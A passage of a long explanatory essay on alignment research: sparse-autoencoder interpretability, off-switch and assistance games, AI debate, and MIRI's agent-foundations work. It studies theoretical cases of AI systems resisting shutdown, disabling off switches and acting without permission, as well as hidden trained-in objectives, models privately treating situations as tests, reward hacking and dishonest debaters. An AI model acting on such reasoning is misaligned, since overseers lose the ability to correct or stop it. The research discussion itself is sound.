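Suppose a network has two neurons and three features. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), citations have (0, 1) and web requests have (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both Korean text and web requests, although their directions differ. Activations of (3, 4) could come from a web request with strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), or from Korean text with strength 3 and a citation with strength 4. If Korean texts with citations are rare, the web request is the better guess. Superposition therefore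 works only if features are *sparse*, so that few are present at once. Otherwise, interference between the features cancels the benefit of packing in more of them, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

### Learning the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes guesses like this for thousands of neurons, without anyone telling it what the features are. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, ..., dₘ and approximates each list of activations x as

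x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, and the coefficients z are zero or positive. A part called the encoder calculates them from x, and most of them should come out as zero. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and b to minimize the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, and λ sets its strength.

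Suppose the dictionary in the example already contains the three correct directions, b is zero and λ is 0.1. Both explanations reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, so they differ only in their penalty. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the web request and 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the Korean text with a citation, so training favors the web request.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are present. Lowering the web request's coefficient from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Later designs avoid this problem. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input. BatchTopK shares a budget of coefficients across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each dictionary entry and ignores coefficients below it.

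Neither term of the loss measures whether the model itself uses the directions in the dictionary. Researchers hoped that a dictionary with a low loss would contain the model's own features.

### One tool for several jobs

Early results encouraged that hope. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer language model. They decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary. Many of the features had short descriptions, such as Arabic text or DNA sequences.

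Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. Some entries responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Researchers could also change the model's behavior by adjusting entries. When they strengthened the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot brought up the bridge in all its answers. The software developer Simon Willison called the work "big advances". OpenAI scaled SAEs to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large public collection of them for its Gemma models.

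People expected SAEs to find the concepts a model really uses, make those concepts editable, and reveal deception. The most ambitious plan, *enumerative safety*, was to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous. The list would have to be complete and accurate, so a few thousand readable entries could not show that the plan would work.

### DeepMind tests for harmful intent

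Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary directly. DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members had designed SAEs themselves, looked for an indirect test. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to expose deception, they should already help with some practical task. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results of using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests.

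The baseline was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from examples that people labeled. The SAE version did the same with the coefficients of one or a few dictionary entries.

The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data because it has far more weights to adjust. But those weights can also fit irrelevant patterns in the training data, such as differences in punctuation. A probe that used only a few meaningful concepts should be less prone to this, so the team expected it to do better on unfamiliar requests.

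The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples, including some harmful requests disguised to look innocent and some harmless tasks with alarming text added. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other sources with other disguises. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

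The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single SAE entry could fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 entries fit them and did well on new requests of the familiar kind, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

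The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAE had evidently lost information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar requests.

The experiment doesn't show why the SAEs did worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not help. The dictionary may also lack some of the right concepts, or represent incidental patterns in the data just as clearly as harmful intent.

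SAEs did help the team clean its data. One entry separated harmful from harmless examples by detecting question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this clue, which probably improved the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone would not have persuaded them to change course. But other groups had found similar problems when using SAEs to probe models, edit their behavior and remove knowledge from them, and most of the successes involved rather contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find compelling cases where they beat the baselines. It cut back its work on SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, though it didn't call them useless. Its decision became part of a wider dispute over how ambitious interpretability research should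 be.

### When the baseline improves

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) ran the broadest test of probing. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing the names of basketball players or guessing whether a headline was on the front page. They also created conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful concepts ought to help: very few examples, many more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

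The main comparison in "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" is between two hypothetical researchers. One has five standard methods, and the other has those five plus probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each task, both choose the method that does best on a validation set and then test it on fresh data. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in the harder conditions either.

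One case suggests why SAE probes do badly on unfamiliar data. A feature that seemed to represent living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. Its description did not reveal that it mostly responded to the English phrase.

In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAEs repeatedly looked useful until the researchers improved the baseline. SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the activations at the end of the text. An earlier Anthropic study had got better results by taking each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When the researchers did this, the share of wins rose to 19.6%, but the baseline was still using only the end of the text. When they let the baseline learn which parts of the text mattered, the share fell to 8.7%.

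The results were similar when they used SAEs to find faults in datasets. One entry flagged ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical, but logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, found them too. Another entry revealed that the AI-written texts in a dataset tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space, which regression could also have revealed. The grammar entry was, however, more accurate than the regression on the mislabeled sentences. SAEs were also convenient, because websites already offered descriptions of their entries.

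Using SAEs to edit model behavior has a similar history. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a large comparison by Wu and colleagues of methods for making a model mention a given concept while still giving a fluent, relevant answer. Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than turning up an SAE entry. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that an entry could affect behavior, but not that an SAE was a good way to change it.

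The negative results are not fully independent of one another. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, for example, worked on both the DeepMind test and the study of 113 datasets. But they had helped develop SAEs and had good reason to want them to perform well.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

Before these tests, researchers mostly judged SAEs by proxy metrics. They measured how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations, how few entries it used, and how well a language model could describe those entries. These metrics are easy to compute, so researchers could evaluate each new design quickly. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones were not significantly better at probing.

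*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the proxies directly. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features present at a time. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct sparsity and number of dictionary entries.

In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs produced reconstructions that captured about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones, because these contribute most to the reconstruction. If a model had features for deceiving its users, they might well be among the rare ones.

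When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. So SAEs can recover features under the right conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have.

With a real model there is no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues deliberately handicapped the SAEs. In one version they fixed the directions in the dictionary at random. In another they fixed at random the part of the encoder that determines which inputs activate each entry. In a "soft-frozen" version the directions started out random and could move only a limited distance. If the usual metrics detect real features, fully trained SAEs should beat these versions easily. But the overall comparison was close:

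| Metric | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the interpretability test, one language model described an entry after seeing texts that activate it. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the entry, when half of them did. The editing test was to change one fact without changing others, for example by changing the model's answer for where Paris is to Japan while keeping its answer that Parisians speak French.

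The comparison makes the random versions look somewhat better than they are, because a soft-frozen direction can turn up to 37 degrees from where it started. That is a large turn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles. The stricter versions did worse. With fully random directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Training clearly adds something, but a score of 0.87 isn't enough to show that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

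Better proxy scores made people more confident that SAEs had found the concepts a model uses, but the scores often showed only that SAEs had found some directions people can describe. A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that match a given concept by chance. Smith and colleagues gave an extreme example, in which most entries detect particular pairs of words and a few entries that people can't interpret do all the reconstruction. The average entry would be easy to interpret, but the dictionary would explain almost nothing about the model.

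### Searching for what nobody has named

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson from its probing test. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not make a probe better at handling unfamiliar data, because the test measured whether classifiers generalize better when they use only a few sensible concepts. The objection is fair, since a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, and a linear probe learns to detect exactly the concept that people have labeled. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap suggested SAEs weren't finding the right concepts.

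The two sides had hoped for different things from SAEs. Marks had always treated them as a kind of fancy clustering, useful even if vague, and agreed that anyone who had counted on enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed.

Peng and colleagues presented a broader defense at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. They argue that most of the negative results concern *known* concepts. You can label examples of harmful intent to detect it, or write a prompt to make a model talk about a bridge. But if you don't know which concept you are looking for, you have nothing to label, and an SAE can give you a list of candidates.

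In one example, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

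In another example, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" and whose second ended with "rabbit". Using a method closely related to SAEs, researchers found that an entry for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. They confirmed this by intervening on the model's activity.

Mistakes matter less when researchers use an SAE to find hypotheses than when they use it to detect harmful requests, where each miss is a failure. An SAE entry may miss half the headlines on its topic, but a researcher can still use it to form a hypothesis and then check that hypothesis by labeling the headlines directly.

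The distinction fits the evidence well, but its proponents drew it after seeing most of the results. They also acknowledge that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts. The distinction narrows the original program, because enumerative safety needed a complete list of concepts and SAEs can make useful suggestions while missing some.

SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used to find unknown concepts. One such use is auditing, in which people look for hidden problems in a model without knowing what they are. Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had secretly trained into a model. SAEs initially seemed to be the best tool, but Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, also worked well. Marks thought this mainly showed that training data are easier to understand than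 people had realized.

A more recent auditing success came from a different method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the new tool outperformed the baselines.

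Marks also co-wrote the paper. Like an SAE, the method aims to find unknown concepts and is trained by reconstruction, but it uses ordinary language instead of a sparse dictionary. Its success is therefore better evidence for that aim than for SAEs.

### Repairs and a rival in late 2026

Researchers have continued to improve SAEs. One known flaw is *absorption*, in which a specific entry sometimes activates in place of a more general one. For example, an entry for animals might not activate on text about dogs because the entry for dogs activates instead. An auditor who relied on the animal entry would wrongly conclude that the text mentioned no animals. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, reduce this problem, but they were also one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of features in the realistic synthetic test.

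*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another repair, Group Bias Adaptation, that works well under the right assumptions. In a synthetic test, the method recovered 100% of the features when its settings covered their true frequencies, but only 3.9% with the wrong settings. Nobody knows the true frequencies in a real model, so it is hard to tell which result to expect.

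The survey's practical advice is close to Peng and colleagues' position. It recommends starting with a well-tuned probe to detect something you can already name, and first trying directions taken straight from a model's activations to control its output. In a test of controlling a model's response language, such directions scored 84.5 and SAE directions scored 42.3, though the two used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, an SAE makes most sense when you want a detailed vocabulary you can reuse for many questions.

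In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher describes meeting people who say that SAEs don't work and imply that people should work on something else. The researcher calls this an overcorrection.

Two publications from Goodfire, an interpretability company, now question whether models need a learned dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find one of the best-known examples, a vision model that appeared to store its concept of a car among neurons for dogs so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

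Cammarata also retrained the vision model with the same size and data but ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were in the new version. If a shortage of neurons had forced the model to mix unrelated concepts, this change should not have helped so much. Cammarata calls the overall account a working hypothesis.

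*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a recent language model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single main role, though some had several. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

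This seriously challenges the case for SAEs, but it doesn't make them redundant. Many SAEs, including the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, analyze the running total that all of a model's layers add to, and you can't learn everything in that total from a readable neuron in one layer. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it carries over to those labs' unpublished architectures. Telling a neuron's texts from random ones is also much like the interpretability test on which partly random dictionaries scored 0.87. However, Tigges and colleagues also compared their neurons with random directions, a check that would have improved the early work on SAEs.

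## What did other alignment researchers do when a counterexample arrived?

While interpretability researchers try to look inside an AI, other alignment researchers started from theory, and some proved encouraging theorems before anyone could build the systems involved. Supporters of assistance games narrowed their claims when critics found counterexamples. Researchers who study debate between AIs have mostly tried to repair their theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) abandoned a line of work.

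### A machine that lets you switch it off

An AI with any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. As the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell's alternative is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine has to work it out from what the person does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a simple case in which a robot is considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch. Being off is worth 0.

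Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, and the human knows which case they are in, she will stop the action if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Even a robot that was 99% sure the action was good would wait, since waiting would be worth 9.9 and acting at once 9.8.

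The general theorem is that if the human always decides correctly, a robot that thinks an action could be either good or bad does best by waiting for the human's decision. Nobody has to program it to obey. Russell expects the same uncertainty to make machines cautious about changing things people may want to keep, so one idea seemed likely to produce several kinds of good behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered humans who make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in this example, and the robot should act without permission once e is above 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should act without permission once e is above 5%. They give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But an overconfident robot would have the same reason to ignore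 its operators.

### Errors that the human can't correct

The theorem also assumes that the robot has the right list of things the human might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper that MIRI supported, shows what a small programming error can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.)

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error is uncertain about θ but not about the sign, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it.

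The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. The other 95% of cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human would do better without the robot. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no incentive to respect it.

Carey then tried several patches. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can ask for the safe action, shut down any robot that refuses, and get 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid situations where the switch works if it can. If the programmers add a large reward for shutting down, non-faulty robots also shut themselves down. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have earned, even a small advantage in avoiding the switch brings the problem back. Carey wanted a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if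 the rest of the system was wrong, and thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance framework.

Even a robot without a bug may stop deferring once it has resolved its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot in the first example could disable the switch, study the human for a while, and find out whether the action is good. It would then act only if the action is good, which is worth 6, the same as waiting for a perfect human. If the human makes mistakes 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 5, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

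*Problem of fully updated deference*, which sets out MIRI's version of this objection, generalizes the point. Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to learn from people, but once it has learned everything it can, it will act on its best estimate just as an AI with a fixed goal would. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. That would be harmless if the AI were sure to learn what people really want, but people need an off switch in case it doesn't. Designers could try making the AI believe that human behavior is uninformative, but then it would also learn nothing from a programmer running towards the switch.

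Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Russell thought the objection required an AI that was completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. In his view, an AI with a better prior would keep asking permission before doing anything that might cause harm. Even if it ended up slightly wrong about human values and people got only 99.9% of what was possible, he thought they would still be far better off than without it.

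Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He doubted that anyone could write down a learning rule that would bring an AI close to human values. If someone did, the AI would be safe to leave in charge, but it still wouldn't let anybody correct it.

The theorem shows that a machine will accept correction if its designers have already got the most difficult part roughly right. Russell has a good answer for small errors, but Yudkowsky and Carey seem to be right about large ones, including errors in the prior itself, and large errors are the main reason to have an off switch.

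### What the defenders claim now

Russell and colleagues at Berkeley have since found a counterexample that requires neither a bug nor an irrational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an AI has code that would delete files the human doesn't want. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

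| Value of running the code | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human has to answer without knowing which version the code is for. She refuses if she has version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees if she has 2.0, where the average is +2. Averaged over all four cases, this is worth (5 − 1)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An AI that only wants to help therefore has a reason to bypass the human. Garber and colleagues prove that the obvious remedies, giving the human more information or the AI less, can make the AI defer less.

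In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that may mishear answers to its questions. It is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has one of 40.5. But if the assistant confuses yes and no with probability e, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41e, so it should book without asking if it mishears more than about 1.2% of answers. Neth also points out that an AI designed to give extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, since new evidence can mislead it.

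Defenders of assistance games have become more careful as a result. In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said that "under certain assumptions" researchers can prove that people will be happy with what the machines do. He also mentioned new failure modes that arise when the players have different information, and said assistance games were still some way from replacing chatbots.

Other defenders, including Russell, now argue that assistance games are a practical way to train helpful AI. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a Minecraft player build a house without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. A simulated player needed 245 actions alone, 241 with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert, and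 179 with the new assistant. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. When the assistant built some walls too high and the player broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

This answers the complaint that assistance games only work in toy problems with a handful of goals, but it doesn't answer Carey's objection, because the assistant practiced on houses from the same collection as the test houses and its reward correctly counted the blocks in the right place. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a second language model judge whether the assistant has completed the user's task, but someone would then have to make sure that its judgments were correct.

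Theorists are also still finding limits on what a machine can infer from behavior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that appears when everything a person would do under one goal also makes sense under another. For example, suppose you think a guest is equally likely to want tea specifically or to be just as happy with coffee. If the guest takes tea, the probability that they specifically want tea rises only to 2/3. The paper's solution relies on people choosing actions that reveal their goals and on the assistant interpreting those actions accordingly, and the paper shows when this gives the best possible result.

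### Two AIs and a human judge

An assistance game depends on the machine understanding the human, whereas debate addresses the problem that the human may not understand what the machine has done. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to win a debate in which they take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

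A result from complexity theory made debate look very powerful. If a single AI presents a proof, a judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

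A board game shows why debate helps. Suppose you want to know whether White can win from some position within ten turns. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to continue. But if two perfect players each try to prove their side right, you only have to watch one game and see who wins.

The result assumes that the debaters always find the best move and that the judge makes no mistakes in the final step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that the result leaves out learning. A protocol may let a judge certify an answer without giving developers a way to train a model that finds it.

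The assumption about perfect play caused trouble first. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people. They had already fixed several weaknesses. For instance, they introduced cross-examination because a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later. But they found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for these *obfuscated arguments*.

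Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but finding the factor could take longer than the age of the universe. If the rules require the honest debater to point to the false claim, a guess has a one in a million chance of being right. The judge can't simply distrust such arguments, because an honest debater might present the same list for a number that really is prime.

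Perfect debaters would find the factor immediately, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. It shows that the theorem concerns debaters nobody can build.

### A repair that also narrows

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes what the second debater has to do. The prover still breaks the question into smaller claims, but the estimator only has to assign each claim a probability, not find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim, with rewards in every round. If the prover can't identify the false claim either, it can't gain from having hidden the error.

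In the example, the estimator can call each of the million claims 99.9999% likely, so the prover won't know where to attack and the dishonest argument no longer wins. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, a guarantee the 2018 theorem lacked.

However, the proof requires a *stable* way of breaking up the problem, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer. The list of ranges isn't stable, because an error of one in a million per claim can turn a certain conclusion into one that is probably false. If the million claims were independent and each had a 99.9999% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37%. So an honest debater can't use the list either, even for a real prime, and has to find a more stable argument.

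Mathematicians repaired Euler's formula so that the old counterexamples became instances of the new rule. The repair to debate stops the dishonest debater, but it also excludes the honest version of the same argument. How much that matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the proof doesn't establish. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) confirms that the stability condition limits the earlier result and offers a new protocol that it calls instance-optimal, a term for methods that do about as well on each problem as any rival could.

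The first tests of the 2025 protocol with trained language models have gone badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Honest play was the winning strategy in theory, but the models didn't learn it in training. They might with better training, and this was a small study of a method that is only a year old. Still, it is direct evidence for the complaint that the theory doesn't account for learning.

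Simpler kinds of debate have done better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges already believed, so that judges got no credit for answers they knew beforehand. Debate helped human judges, especially the less confident ones. When weaker AI models judged, the results ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy. The mixed results with AI judges matter because developers can't have a person judge every training debate.

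*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate made models less likely to learn tricks that get high scores from an AI judge without doing the task well. People need debate most for "fuzzy" tasks that no program can grade, and the paper leaves those to future work.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* found that on code and logic problems, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference to the judge's accuracy. The 2018 theorem depends on many rounds of argument, so a method that works because of one good criticism may be useful without confirming the theory.

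People who rely on the repair acknowledge that it is unfinished. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI safe, including good human input, a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible behaviors, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Even then, the sketch covers only situations where no single mistake would be a disaster.

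### MIRI stops

MIRI has changed direction several times, and people often conflate two of its research efforts. According to MIRI, it focused on *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of what a reliable reasoning machine would be, from 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it prioritized a different, "engineering-heavy" set of projects.

Agent foundations included the decision theory behind UDT and FDT. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* listed it alongside reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics and Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection concerns an agent that wants to build a smarter successor. The agent can't predict exactly what the successor will do, because it would then be just as smart, so it needs general grounds for trusting the successor.

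Suppose the successor will carry out a plan only if it can prove the plan is safe. The original agent would like to prove that any plan the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same consistent axioms, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can prove "if this plan is provably safe, then it is safe" only for plans it can already prove safe itself. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only one with still weaker axioms, and so on.

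In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI made progress with *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated betting market. The method requires that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Surprisingly many good properties follow from this condition. A logical inductor learns to give about a 10% chance to each possible value of a distant digit of pi, long before it can calculate the digit. It also learns to trust its own future probabilities. Conditional on later giving a statement at least a 70% chance, it already gives that statement at least about a 70% chance. Löb's theorem doesn't block this kind of trust because it involves probabilities instead of proofs.

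Logical induction largely solved one problem on the agenda, at least in theory, but left related problems unsolved. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. An agent that trusts its own future beliefs also doesn't automatically have reason to trust a successor with a different design. And a logical inductor doesn't determine how to act, which is why the five-and-ten problem came back when researchers tried to build a decision theory on it.

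In 2020, MIRI abandoned the research directions it had started in 2017 but continued its work on agent foundations. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" on the 2017 directions, and its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was "scaling back" work on them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said they had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope" in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI considered its most interesting public research of the year to be Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, both theoretical work in the tradition of agent foundations.

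Institutes rarely say so plainly that their own favored research has failed. Soares and Yudkowsky cited slow progress and their own loss of hope, not a decisive counterexample. MIRI had kept most of the work private, so outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were wrong or just difficult, or whether another team could have rescued them. Outsiders also have little information to help them avoid the same mistakes.

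In January 2024 MIRI made a broader change and put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become more pessimistic about technical alignment work succeeding in time unless governments first slowed AI development. This concern about time would have been a reason to change course even if agent foundations had been going well.

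## Has the same thing happened in physics, mathematics and machine learning?

MIRI's leaders dropped their 2017 research because they had lost hope in it, although nobody had proved it wrong. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave up a much more ambitious program in a similar way in the late 1880s.

### Atoms as rings in a fluid

In January 1867 Kelvin watched his friend Peter Guthrie Tait make smoke rings in Edinburgh. Nine years earlier the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that whirling rings can neither form nor disappear in a frictionless fluid. Kelvin proposed that such a fluid fills all space and that atoms are rings in it. Rings can be linked or knotted in countless ways, so different shapes might be different elements.

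In *The Vortex Atom*, Kragh (2002) traces how much this idea seemed to explain. It explained why atoms are permanent without assuming that they were infinitely hard. Vortex rings also vibrate at definite frequencies, which might be why each element gives off light of particular colors. Sodium's yellow light is a close pair of colors, and Kelvin suggested that a sodium atom was two nearly equal rings linked like a chain. James Clerk Maxwell admired the theory because the laws of fluids fixed all of a ring's properties once it was moving, leaving nothing to adjust.

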